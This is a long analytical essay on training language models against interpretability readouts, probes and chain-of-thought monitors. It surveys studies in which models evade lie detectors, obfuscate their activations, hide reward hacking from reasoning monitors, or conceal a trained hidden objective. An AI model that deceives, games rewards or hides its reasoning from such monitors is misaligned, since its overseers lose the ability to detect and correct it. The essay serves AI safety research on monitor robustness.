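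The rule keeps the reading useful as evidence. The essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* explains that a model trained to score well on a measurement will probably do so whether or not it is aligned, so a good score at the end of training is weak evidence of alignment.

### Picking the lowest of a hundred readings

Suppose a developer trains 100 models and keeps the one with the lowest reading. Across the models, $T$ and $E$ are independent, and each follows the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. $R$ then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The lowest of 100 standard normal draws averages −2.51, so the chosen model's expected reading is −2.51 × 1.41, or −3.55. The expected value of $T$ for a given reading $r$ depends on how much of the variance in $R$ comes from $T$:

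$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid R = r] = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}\; r$$

Here the fraction is one half, so the expected $T$ is −1.77. The chosen model is better than average, but by only half the margin shown in its reading.

If the standard deviation of the error doubles, the fraction drops to one fifth. The expected reading improves to −5.61, while the expected $T$ worsens to −1.12. A developer who compared tools by how far selection had lowered their readings would therefore prefer the worse one.

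| Models to choose from | Standard deviation of $E$ | Expected $R$ | Expected $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | −3.55 | −1.77 |
| 100 | 2 | −5.61 | −1.12 |
| 10,000 | 1 | −5.45 | −2.72 |
| 10,000 | 2 | −8.61 | −1.72 |

Choosing from 10,000 models with the noisier tool gives about the same $T$ as choosing from 100 with the better one. This form of the law is called regressional Goodhart, after regression to the mean. It is fairly benign because more selection always improves $T$, though by less than it improves the reading.

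### Errors with heavy tails

The result is benign because extreme errors are very rare in a normal distribution. For a model to read −10, $T$ and $E$ must add up to −10. If both are standard normal, an even split of −5 and −5 is about 70 billion times as likely as an average $T$ of 0 with an error of −10.

Now suppose that the error follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. An average $T$ with an error of −10 is then about 20,000 times as likely as the even split. The expected $T$ is only about −0.4 for a model that reads −10 and about −0.2 for one that reads −20, so beyond a certain point, expected $T$ gets worse as the reading improves.

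Kwa and colleagues call the limit of this process catastrophic Goodhart. They work with rewards, where higher is better, and study how true utility changes when one accepts only options whose measured reward exceeds a rising threshold. If the measurement error is independent of utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, expected utility returns to what it was without selection. If the error's tail falls off fast enough and utility has no upper limit, expected utility grows without bound.

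Developers often try to limit such problems by penalising a model for drifting from its starting point. They measure the drift with KL divergence, which quantifies how much two probability distributions differ. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. A model can behave almost exactly as before but, on rare occasions, produce an output with an enormous reward, which greatly raises the average reward while barely increasing the divergence.

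Kwa and colleagues also examined the rewards that two open reward models (networks trained to score answers) gave to thousands of texts, and found them mostly consistent with light tails. This is mildly reassuring about reward models, but it doesn't show how an interpretability tool's errors are distributed. The favourable theorems also require the error to be independent of utility, an assumption they think fails in practice.

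A reading with a fixed floor, such as the share of positions where "deceive" appears, can't have arbitrarily large errors, so it avoids the catastrophic failure they can cause. But a model that never deceives and a model the tool can't read would both score zero, so further selection on that reading couldn't separate them.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can predict the point at which more optimisation starts to do harm, because that would require a mathematical description of the gap between the measurement and the intention. They conclude that the optimisation of general-purpose AI needs a principled limit. Their argument supports caution about optimising heavily against a readout, but it does not show that any given tool is close to failing.

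### When training can change the error

In the selection model, each candidate has a fixed error, and choosing one doesn't change it. Training changes models, so it can push the error below zero in a model whose reading would otherwise have been accurate.

How much training lowers $E$ rather than $T$ depends on how much performance on the main task is lost by lowering each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training has to lower a reading by 4 points, and that each point reduces performance by 3 units if it comes from $T$ and 1 unit if it comes from $E$. The solution that loses the least performance takes all 4 points from $E$ and leaves $T$ unchanged. If a point from $E$ reduced performance by 5 units instead, all 4 would come from $T$. If each further point taken from either one reduced performance by more than the last, the 4 points would usually come from both.

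Neel Nanda makes the same point in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, generally finds the solution that is easiest to reach. The tool therefore has to be very robust if the model can do well on its task only by defeating it, but if the model has an acceptable alternative, defeating the tool only has to be harder than adopting that alternative.

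A simple probe may be easy to defeat. In *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning Systems Will Probably Look Like "Training on Interp"*, the blogger williawa considers a probe for reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. The behaviour is probably spread across the model, whereas the probe reads a single direction. Changing large circuits takes much more training than slightly shifting one representation, so training against the probe may stop it from detecting reward hacking without removing the behaviour.

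How hard it is for a model to really improve also depends on what else the developer rewards. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* uses a framework from Kaufmann and colleagues, in which a reward for the chain of thought can be aligned with the reward for the output, orthogonal to it, or in conflict with it. Kaufmann and colleagues predict that only a conflicting reward makes the chain of thought less useful for monitoring. The two rewards conflict if a model can earn task reward by cheating on tests while a readout penalises thoughts of cheating, because the model then has to give up task reward to become honest. If the developer fixes the tests so that cheating no longer earns reward, the same penalty is much less dangerous.

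The Jacobian lens uses a matrix derived from the model it reads. If a developer keeps the original matrix during training, it describes the changing model less and less accurately, so the lens's error can grow even if training does not reward that error. If the developer refits the matrix, the training target changes whenever the weights change. Maier and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which a deployed system changes the data it learns from, but leave it out of their main argument because research on it is too preliminary.

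### How the pressure reaches a model

Optimisation puts the strongest pressure on a readout when gradients pass through the tool itself. The lens consists of a matrix product, a rescaling and a softmax, all of which are differentiable, so a developer can add the reading to the loss and use backpropagation to compute how every weight affects it. Each training step then moves all the weights in a direction that lowers the reading.

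The developer can also compute the reading after each attempt and subtract it from the reward, without taking derivatives through the tool. This changes the reading more slowly than a gradient would, because the reward contains no direct information about which internal change made one attempt score better than another. In the comments on his post, Nanda says this method worries him less, though it could still break a probe. One commenter is more worried by it, because a gradient through one probe will most likely disable only that probe, whereas a reward might teach the model to think in ways that other probes also miss. It is therefore unclear which method would do more damage beyond the probe used in training.

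Choosing among finished checkpoints is weaker still, since picking one of 100 models conveys at most 6.6 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of 100). In the normal model with equal variances, only about one candidate in 1.3 trillion would have a readout of −10 or lower. Selection alone can't realistically find one, but a gradient might build one step by step.

Developers put the weakest pressure on a readout when they keep changing the training method until the model passes an audit. Goodfire's *Intentional Design* describes current practice as guess-and-check, in which developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the set-up and repeat. Goodfire is an interpretability company with an interest in replacing this loop, but its description is fair. The readout isn't part of any loss or reward, but each audit influences which model comes next. This pressure is also the easiest to overlook,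 because a developer can truthfully say that nobody trained on the readout.

A detector that only runs on a deployed model creates no optimisation pressure until someone acts on its results. According to a passage quoted in the comments on Mowshowitz's post about J-space, even detectors used this way are risky because they push things "into the shadow". This can happen if, for example, the developer removes flagged conversations from the next model's training data.

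With enough optimisation, an investigator might also make any model look misaligned, as Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* cautions.

### Why selection is weaker but not harmless

In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, Matt MacDermott gives a numerical example of selecting models with a test. Suppose 10 percent of the models a developer trains are aligned, 90 percent of aligned models pass the test, and 90 percent of misaligned models fail it. Out of 1,000 models, 90 of the 100 aligned ones pass, and so do 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. A developer who discards failures and keeps the first model to pass has a 50 percent chance of an aligned model.

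Suppose the developer adds the test to the loss instead of discarding models that fail, and that every misaligned model that fails is very close to a misaligned model that passes. Training will probably move the failing models to their passing neighbours. All 1,000 models would then pass, but only 100 would be aligned, so the chance that a passing model is aligned would be back to 10 percent. Discarding models leaves the test's error rates unchanged because no model has been trained to pass it.

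MacDermott compares this to finding a French speaker by asking passers-by to translate a phrase. If they have no warning, the first person to succeed probably speaks French. If a poster announces the phrase and a large prize, people will look up the translation.

He acknowledges that selecting models that pass a test helps little when few models are aligned and the test is weak. If only 1 percent of models are aligned and aligned models are twice as likely to pass, a passing model has about a 2 percent chance of being aligned. Developers also use earlier results to decide what to try next, so they can overfit to a test even if they never train on it. Experience with machine learning suggests this is a much smaller problem than overfitting to training data.

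The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. A comment on *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, calls this very unrealistic. The same people produce all the attempts, using similar data and ideas. In the extreme case, there is a 10 percent chance that all of the developer's methods work and a 90 percent chance that none do. With the same test, a model that passes first time still has a 50 percent chance of being aligned. The chance falls to 10 percent if one model fails before another passes, and to 1.2 percent if two fail first. The number of failed audits is therefore evidence about whether the final model is aligned, and a report that mentions only the final pass omits it.

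The reply's main point is that keeping a test out of training is not always best. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a passing model is aligned:

$$\frac{P(\text{aligned} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{misaligned})} \times \frac{P(\text{aligned})}{P(\text{misaligned})}$$

Training on the test usually lowers the first factor on the right, but it may raise the second. In MacDermott's example, the factors are 9 and 1/9, which gives even odds. If training on the test made the test uninformative but raised the share of aligned models from 10 to 60 percent, the odds would improve to 1 × 1.5. The developer would also need only one training run, compared with an average of between five and six under selection. However, the developer could not use the test to tell whether the share had risen to 60 percent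 or stayed at 10.

### The case that a readout can withstand pressure

Nanda objects to treating internal states as a special case. All training optimises an imperfect proxy for good behaviour, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow this for a model's answers but forbid it for its internals. Internal states might make some goals easier to specify, such as doing the right thing for the right reason rather than because someone is watching.

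In a reply quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, Bronson Schoen argues that it matters which checks a developer has left. If training on answers merely hides a problem, the developer can still inspect the chain of thought and then the internal states. If training on internal states makes the bad readings disappear, one obvious explanation is that the internal states are now obfuscated. Nanda answers that interpretability is a collection of tools, which need not all fail together.

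Under either position, how much harm a given penalty will do depends on how much pressure the developer applies and how hard it is for the model to change the reading without changing the property. This may be harder with a workspace readout than with an ordinary probe, because the model relies on the contents of its workspace to reason.

Nanda's review of the workspace paper suggests that if many circuits share one direction for "basketball", training that moved it would have to change all of them together, or some of them could no longer use the concept. The ablation results are consistent with this, since removing the most active J-lens directions reduced Claude's accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero.

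The protection has limits. Nanda notes that if only one circuit ever reads a concept, and only when one other circuit has produced it, the two may not use the shared direction. A narrow, much-practised form of misbehaviour could work like this. Gurnee and colleagues similarly suggest that training might reinforce a misaligned behaviour until it becomes a fixed circuit that bypasses J-space, as other automatic processing does. In that case, the training would reduce the model's need for the states that made the readout hard to fake.

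Moreover, the cost protects the direction that the model uses, which is not exactly the one the lens measures. Take Nanda's figure of a 0.6 cosine similarity between the two. With all vectors of length 1, the lens vector $v$ is a mixture of the concept's direction $c$ and an unrelated direction $u$:

$$v = 0.6\,c + 0.8\,u, \qquad v^\top h = 0.6\,(c^\top h) + 0.8\,(u^\top h)$$

The circuits that rely on the concept constrain only the first term of the reading. The second term is error, which might be easy to change. A more accurate lens would therefore give readings that are harder to fake.

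### Less than a tenth of the variance

J-lens vectors account for at most 10 percent of the variance in Claude's activations beyond what random directions explain. This seems to count against the idea that the readout is hard to fake. If 25 active vectors shared 10 percent of the variance equally and did not overlap, each would account for 0.4 percent. Removing one would move an activation by about 6 percent of its typical distance from the average activation, and a penalty on large changes to activations would do little to discourage this.

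But training penalises a change by how much it hurts performance on the task, not by its size, and small components can matter a great deal. In the verbal-report experiment, the J-space part of a concept held only a small share of its variance, yet swapping that part brought the new item into the model's top five answers far more often than swapping the remainder did. Faking the readout could therefore hurt performance badly, even though the J-space part holds little of the variance.

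The other 90 percent is a more serious problem because it has plenty of room for the same information. In the reasoning experiment, the results of swapping the remainder suggest that Claude mostly reasons through J-space now. But nothing in its training had penalised this, so the swaps don't show how hard it would be to move the reasoning elsewhere.

The argument that a readout is hard to fake can be tested. If a model still needs a concept in order to misbehave, training that removes the concept from the readout should make the model worse at misbehaving. If the concept disappeared from the readout but the model misbehaved just as effectively, that would show the readout was easy to fake.

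## Experiments that train models against a detector or a monitor

Researchers have trained models against detectors several times, usually with probes rather than the Jacobian lens. Some of the resulting models became more honest or less harmful, while others only learned to evade the detector.

### A coding task that tempts the model to cheat

*The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), by Taufeeque and colleagues at the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, studies obfuscation in a fairly realistic setting. Earlier studies had rewarded models directly for harmful output, but this one used coding problems, where a model earns reward when its program passes tests. A model can pass by hardcoding, or writing the expected answers into the program instead of solving the problem. Models start doing this during reinforcement learning without special encouragement. The researchers used a probe to look for deception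 in the model's activations and lowered the reward when the probe responded.

Training a model against the probe can have three outcomes. The model may be honest. It may keep misleading the user while its activations change so that the probe no longer detects it (obfuscated activations). Or it may write a different deceptive text that the probe misses, typically one that justifies the shortcut (an obfuscated policy). The probe's score can be low in all three cases, so a developer needs another check to tell them apart, such as looking for hardcoded answers in the programs.

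The penalty itself encouraged only altered text. The mathematics of reinforcement learning explains why. Let $\pi_\theta(y)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ writes the text $y$, $R(y)$ the reward from the tests, and $p_\theta(y)$ the probe's score while the model writes $y$. With a penalty of weight $\lambda$, training tries to increase the average of $R(y) - \lambda\,p_\theta(y)$. The exact gradient of this average has two parts:

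$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R(y) - \lambda\,p_\theta(y))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y)\big]$$

Policy gradient methods, the usual reinforcement learning algorithms for language models, treat the probe's score as a fixed number attached to each text and make texts with better scores more likely. They leave out the part of the gradient that would lower the probe's score on a text without changing the text. A penalty in the reward can therefore teach a model to word its cheating differently, but it doesn't directly push the model to change the activations behind the same words.

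In some runs, activations changed enough to defeat the probe, both with and without the penalty. Reinforcement learning had shifted the model's representations, so the probe, which was fitted before training, no longer matched them. Part of the shift was in what the models represented as acceptable. If a model comes to represent hardcoding as a normal way to answer, it may no longer represent it as deceptive, so a deception probe has little to detect even though the user is still misled. A workspace readout could fail in the same way, since "deceive" would presumably appear only if the model represented its own behaviour as deceptive.

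Training produced honest models when the probe's penalty and the KL penalty for drifting from the starting model were both high enough. A plausible reason is that the probe's penalty outweighs the reward for detectable cheating, while the KL penalty keeps the model from moving to unusual texts or unfamiliar activations, where the probe makes more mistakes.

### Lies that pass the detector

A detector can also influence training without scoring the model being trained. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, an earlier FAR.AI study, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a lie detector to help label data. In their scenario, a developer has cheap labellers, who prefer lies they don't notice, and expensive labellers, who always recognise lies. The detector's output determines which answers the expensive labellers review.

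The researchers built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with background information, a truthful answer and a lie. In one example, the background says that a faulty filter led an app to recommend age-inappropriate content to children. The company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the lie is that nothing has. The detector was a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, fitted on 5 percent of the examples. An undetected lie earned a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1, and a detected lie −1.

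These rewards favour lying only if the model can choose its lies well. If the detector catches a share $p$ of lies and the model lies indiscriminately, its average reward is

$$2(1-p) - p = 2 - 3p$$

which is below the reward for honesty whenever the detector catches more than a third of lies. Against a detector that caught 57 percent, indiscriminate lying would earn about 0.3. Yet the model trained against that detector lied in 93 percent of its answers. It had learned to produce the kinds of lie that the detector misses.

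The model did this only through its wording. The detector always read the original model's activations, so changes to the trained model's activations could not affect the labels. With the weakest KL penalties, the answers became formulaic. They opened with a note about responding with caution and went on to say what "initial reports" suggest. At the default setting, the answers were much more varied and fluent.

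The detector's accuracy was one of three factors that determined whether the model became honest. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm in which the model generates several answers to each question, the model lied in more than 85 percent of answers when the detector caught less than roughly 70 to 75 percent of lies. When the detector caught 95 percent, the model lied in 8 percent of answers.

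The KL penalty, which keeps the trained model close to the starting model, also affected how often models lied. With a detector that caught about 70 percent of lies, strengthening the penalty brought deception towards zero, while weakening it led to undetected lies in about 90 percent of answers. The penalty made much less difference with a detector that caught about 90 percent of lies. Cundy and Gleave's starting models were already fairly honest, so keeping the trained models close to them kept those models honest too. A developer who started with a deceptive model couldn't count on the same protection.

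The third factor was exploration. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on fixed pairs of answers, so the model never learns which of its own lies would get past the detector. DPO kept deception below 25 percent for realistic detectors, partly because it is a weaker optimiser. Giving GRPO a more accurate reward model, which made it easier to learn what the detector misses, generally led to more deception.

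Against the 57 percent detector, nearly all of the trained model's answers scored below the labellers' threshold, but many still scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught many of the lies but raised more false alarms. A developer who looked only at the number of alarms would have missed that the model had learned to stay below a particular threshold.

The study used one dataset and simulated labellers, and it did not measure how useful an answer was apart from whether it was true. Cundy and Gleave are unsure what would happen with larger models. Probes tend to be more accurate on larger models, but these models may also need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses.

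Labels can also come from choosing among several answers. Papadatos and Freedman (2024) added a sycophancy probe to such a procedure and reduced sycophancy. As when selecting among finished models, this procedure does not create answers to satisfy the probe, but a model later trained on the chosen answers might still learn to produce answers that satisfy it.

### Probes that follow the model

Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, applied the strongest kind of pressure, passing gradients through the probe. Their training therefore includes the part of the gradient that policy gradient methods leave out. For each token that the model writes, the loss from one probe is

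$$\max(0,\; 1 + z)$$

where $z$ is the probe's score, which is positive for harmful or dishonest text. The loss falls to zero once the score reaches −1. A KL penalty on ordinary, harmless conversations keeps the model's other abilities intact. The loss contains no examples of good answers.

The harmfulness experiments used a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed, and Mistral 7B, which had not been trained to refuse. They compared fixed probes with probes adjusted after every update of the model. Each adjustment used the same 750 harmful and 750 harmless labelled answers, but with activations from the current version of the model.

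With fixed probes, the loss fell to zero, but the models still complied with harmful requests, and their average harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations had only moved across the probe's boundary. With adjusted probes, harmfulness fell substantially and scores on general benchmarks stayed close to their starting values. The results differ because the labels define what counts as harmful independently of where the model stores the concept, so moving the concept to a different direction evades the probe only until the next adjustment.

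The same method raised Qwen3-14B's honesty score on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. The score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with several at once. In one example, a user asked for an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed. The original model wrote the article, but the trained model objected that the animal had existed.

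The results on harmfulness are less satisfying when one reads the answers. At the checkpoints the researchers selected, at most 1 percent of answers were explicit refusals. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama gave a recipe for a chicken dish that was "the bomb". Other answers looked like compliance but contained nothing usable, and a large share, especially from Mistral, were incoherent. The models did become less harmful, but the probes specified only what to avoid, and a model can avoid it by producing incoherent text. In the honesty experiment, by contrast, the answers stayed coherent and relevant.

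The researchers then fitted new linear probes to the finished models. They scored the probes on a standard measure of how well a probe separates two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The new probes scored 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 and 0.99 for probes on the original models. So training against a probe had not removed either concept from the activations, even when the training probes were nonlinear.

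This finding is compatible with the change in behaviour because the training loss and the main test use different texts. The loss penalises activations on answers the model writes itself, while the new probes read activations on labelled answers from the dataset, which the model only has to process. A model can stop writing harmful text and still recognise it. The test is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a new probe would catch a model that had learned to hide a harmful plan of its own. Other researchers have evaded activation-based detectors in deliberate tests, so Libon and colleagues treat their models' resistance to attack as a proof of concept.

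Results on which methods are safe are partly different for toxicity. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) compared training with a probe to training with an ordinary text classifier. When the probe chose the preferred answers for DPO, toxicity remained easier to detect inside the model than after training with the classifier. Supervised fine-tuning with the probe as a penalty did not have this advantage. Wehner and Fritz conclude that ordinary linear probes remain useful for monitoring after preference training, or if the developer can refit them. Libon and colleagues' results support the point about refitting. Using several probes at once helped only a little. Toxic text is easy to recognise without looking inside a model, so developers need probes much less for toxicity than for deception.

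### The closest test on J-space

All of these studies use probes. In *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space*, Mosafer (2026) trained four open base models, with 135 million to 1.5 billion parameters, against a readout from the Jacobian lens.

He measured how well the lens's output separates dangerous requests from safe ones at the last token of the request, before the model has written anything. For each of 313 dangerous and 250 safe requests, he took the 100 highest-ranked words at each layer and counted those on a list of safety-related words, giving more weight to higher ranks. The recognition score is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous request gets a higher weighted count than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

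Mosafer then trained each model with DPO on 2,424 pairs in which the preferred answer was a refusal. A second version added a penalty on harm-related words in the readout:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda \cdot \text{average count of harm words in the lens output}$$

He fitted the lens to the base model and kept it fixed during training, with $\lambda = 1$.

| Model size | Recognition before training | After ordinary DPO | After penalised DPO | Refusals before and after ordinary DPO |
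|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.668 | 0.758 | 0.758 | 0% → 64% |
| 360 million | 0.489 | 0.513 | 0.512 | 2% → 64% |
| 0.5 billion | 0.728 | 0.541 | 0.553 | 5% → 96% |
| 1.5 billion | 0.537 | 0.634 | 0.634 | 28% → 99% |

In the most striking result, ordinary preference training made a model with 0.5 billion parameters refuse almost every dangerous request, while the lens's accuracy at detecting danger fell almost to chance. The training did not penalise the readout. If the result is real, training a model on its answers alone can make the lens's readout stop matching the model's behaviour.

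There is good reason to doubt this result, which comes from a single training run. When Mosafer repeated the scoring with random halves of his list of safety words, the score fell in only 105 of 200 repetitions, so the result depends heavily on which words are on the list. A simpler explanation is that the model may have learned to refuse, and to prepare safety-related words, whatever the request, because every training pair rewarded a refusal. This is more likely because the safe requests came from XSTest, a set designed to look dangerous at first sight. The recognition score would then fall because the readouts for safe requests had become more like those for dangerous ones. The model's refusal rate on the safe requests would help to test this explanation.

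Results were mixed for models post-trained by their own developers. At 0.5 billion parameters, the post-trained model's recognition was again lower than the base model's (0.564 against 0.665). It was higher at 1.5 billion parameters (0.790 against 0.530) and for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model (0.965 against 0.582). Mosafer also found that a linear probe could distinguish dangerous from safe requests almost perfectly, both in models that refuse and in models that comply, so a poor lens readout doesn't mean that the activations lack the information.

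The penalty made almost no difference on any of the four models, but this is weak evidence that the readout resists training pressure. The penalty used a count of ranked words, which changes only when a word moves up or down the ranking, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Unless the code replaced the count with a smooth substitute, the penalty could barely influence the weights. The penalty also targeted harm-related words, while the recognition score counts safety-related ones, so the score could have stayed the same even if the penalty had worked.

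Mosafer also looked for a link between the lens and older work on safety directions. He took the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests as the danger direction $d_\ell$ at each layer $\ell$, and measured how strongly the lens carries it towards the output compared with random directions $v$ of the same length:

$$A_\ell = \frac{\|W_U J_\ell\, d_\ell\|}{\text{median over } v \text{ of } \|W_U J_\ell\, v\|}$$

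The largest value was about 2.8, so some layers do amplify the direction, but across layers amplification was only weakly related to how well the lens recognised danger. Steering showed that the measure is descriptive, not causal. In the post-trained 1.5-billion-parameter model, at the layer with the highest amplification, adding the danger direction lowered recognition from 0.787 to 0.761, and subtracting it raised recognition to 0.807. Both effects are small and the opposite of what would be expected if the amplified direction were responsible for recognition. Steering changes dangerous and safe requests alike, so it isn't a very sensitive test of what separates them.

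The models are much smaller than Claude, and the lens counts effects only on the current position, whereas the standard lens also counts effects on future words. Refitting the lens with a different random seed changed the recognition scores noticeably, especially on the smallest models. Mosafer also states, citing Gurnee and colleagues, that J-space emerged during post-training. This conflicts with the results of Gurnee and colleagues, who also read concepts in a base model. Mosafer's own measurements count against it too, since the lens recognised danger well in the base version of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, with a score of 0.903.

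### Penalties on written reasoning

Developers have more experience applying training pressure to the chain of thought, which they can monitor by reading it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls such monitoring a promising but possibly fragile opportunity and urges developers to consider how their training decisions affect monitorability.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI had a monitor read a model's chain of thought during reinforcement learning and penalised reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat. The written reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor, but the model kept cheating. They called this obfuscated reward hacking.

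Google later found a similar effect in a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes it as a small run that was not part of any production model. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), solution features associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more common during training, while words about hacking became 61 percent less common in the reasoning. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

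These figures measure different things, but they can be combined. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26 percent as the features associated with them, there would be 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The number never mentioned would rise from about 11 to 46, while the number mentioned at least once would fall only from about 89 to 80. The 61 percent drop in vocabulary would then mainly reflect less discussion of each hack. A monitor that needs only one clear admission would lose less than that drop suggests, although it would still miss about four times as many hacks as before.

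In a similar run after Google hid the reasoning, which removed the direct pressure on it, the amount of talk about hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty on the reasoning is therefore the most likely cause of the decline. Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents this policy as part of Google's approach to safety.

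This kind of monitoring faces threats other than deliberate penalties. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, based on the institute's tests of models before release.

### How far the comparison with activations holds

Both kinds of penalty can remove the evidence of a behaviour without removing the behaviour itself. This risk is greatest when the model can do the task without expressing the penalised thought. The coding model in Google's run could evidently take many shortcuts without discussing them, just as Claude can use a passage's tense without naming it in its workspace.

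The chain of thought is part of the text $y$ that the model writes, so in reinforcement learning a policy gradient directly lowers the probability of penalised words. It has no comparable direct effect on the activations behind a given text, so the results on written reasoning probably overstate how quickly a penalty in the reward would corrupt an activation readout. The comparison understates the risk from a loss that passes gradients through the detector, because that loss acts on the activations themselves. Libon and colleagues' fixed probes failed under this kind of training.

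Models may also have more deliberate control over their written reasoning than over their activations. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its chain of thought very well when instructed to, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the relevant benchmark did not yet exist. The open models that Kowalski and colleagues tested had only partial control over their activations.

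Training against a chain-of-thought monitor differs from training against a probe mainly in what evidence remains afterwards. If a model leaves a shortcut out of its chain of thought, even a better monitor reading the same text will find little evidence of it, except in the answer. If training changes a model's activations so that a probe no longer works, another probe may still be able to read the information, as in Libon and colleagues' models. A developer can then fit a new probe if reliable labels are available.

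The Jacobian lens has some of the weaknesses of each. It reads activations, so other tools can check the same states. But refitting it would probably offer less protection than refitting a probe. A probe is fitted to labels for a property such as harmfulness, so refitting can find that property wherever the model stores it, whereas the lens is tied to words the model might say. If training made a model less disposed to say "deceive" about its own deception, a newly fitted lens would accurately reflect that change and still miss the deception.

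### No large model trained against the lens

As of early December 2026, nobody has published an experiment that trains a large model against the Jacobian lens. The largest model Mosafer trained has 1.5 billion parameters, and his penalty may have had no effect. Reflection training changed the workspace of a production-sized Claude model, but its loss did not use the lens. Goodfire's proposals for using interpretability in training do not include such an experiment.

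The existing studies suggest that an informative experiment would use a penalty with a working gradient, a task on which the model needs the penalised concept, and a measure of misbehaviour that doesn't depend on the lens. It would also compare a fixed lens with one refit during training, since that choice decided the outcome for probes.

| Study | How the detector or monitor entered training | Outcome | Main limit |
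|---|---|---|---|
| Taufeeque and colleagues | A deception probe's penalty in the reward | Honesty with strong probe and KL penalties; otherwise altered text or altered activations | One form of cheating, in code |
| Cundy and Gleave | A lie detector helped to label the training data | Over 85% deception with GRPO and weak detectors; under 25% with DPO | One dataset; simulated labellers |
| Libon and colleagues | Gradients through the probe | Models evaded fixed probes; adjusted probes reduced harm and lying, and new probes still worked | Few refusals and much disrupted text in the harmfulness tests |
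| Wehner and Fritz | A probe chose preferred answers or added a penalty | Detection held up better after DPO; no such advantage after supervised fine-tuning | Toxicity is easy to detect from text |
| Mosafer | DPO with and without a penalty on the lens readout | At 0.5 billion parameters, refusals rose and recognition fell almost to chance, even without the penalty | Small models; one run at that size; doubtful gradient |
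| Baker and colleagues | A penalty on the chain of thought | Cheating continued while the reasoning stopped triggering the monitor | Tests text, not activations |
| Google | An accidental penalty on the chain of thought | Unmentioned share of reward hacks rose from 11.2% to 36.4% | One small run, analysed afterwards |

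## What the readout misses and how often it is wrong

The Jacobian lens makes mistakes even when nobody trains a model against it. An investigator studying one strange transcript can follow up a misleading word and then drop it. Nobody can check every result this way when an automatic alarm runs on millions of conversations, so the alarm's users need to know how often it is wrong.

### What the lens has found in audits

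Before releasing a model, Anthropic audits it by placing it in situations that might provoke bad behaviour. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies the lens to several of these audits. In one, an auditing agent told Claude Opus 4.5 to search for whatever it was curious about. The model looked up recent interpretability research, and the agent returned fabricated results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. The model ignored these results in its reply and described advances in interpretability that it had made up.

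The model apparently treated the fabricated results as a prompt injection, which is text planted in a model's input to manipulate it. Inside those results, the lens showed "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison", whereas the transcript alone suggests that the model was covering up bad news about its maker. Neel Nanda writes in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* that he would not have thought of the prompt injection explanation on a first reading, and he counts the case as strong support for using the lens to generate hypotheses. The explanation doesn't excuse the invented findings, and Gurnee and colleagues did not remove the "injection" concepts to check whether they caused the omission.

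Another audit used a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. Gurnee and colleagues read the lens at the start of the model's replies to unrelated questions, requests that touched on one of the biases, and questions about the model itself. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words for all three kinds of prompt. Neither word appeared in a model trained without the hidden objective, and the logit lens showed neither in the model trained with it.

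The researchers already knew which two words to count. Someone who didn't would have had to notice them in a list of mostly words like "chat", "assistant" and "bot". Nanda is still very impressed, because many researchers had needed a while to find this objective. He cautions that narrow training may make a model represent its training topic all the time, so the result may not hold for ordinary models.

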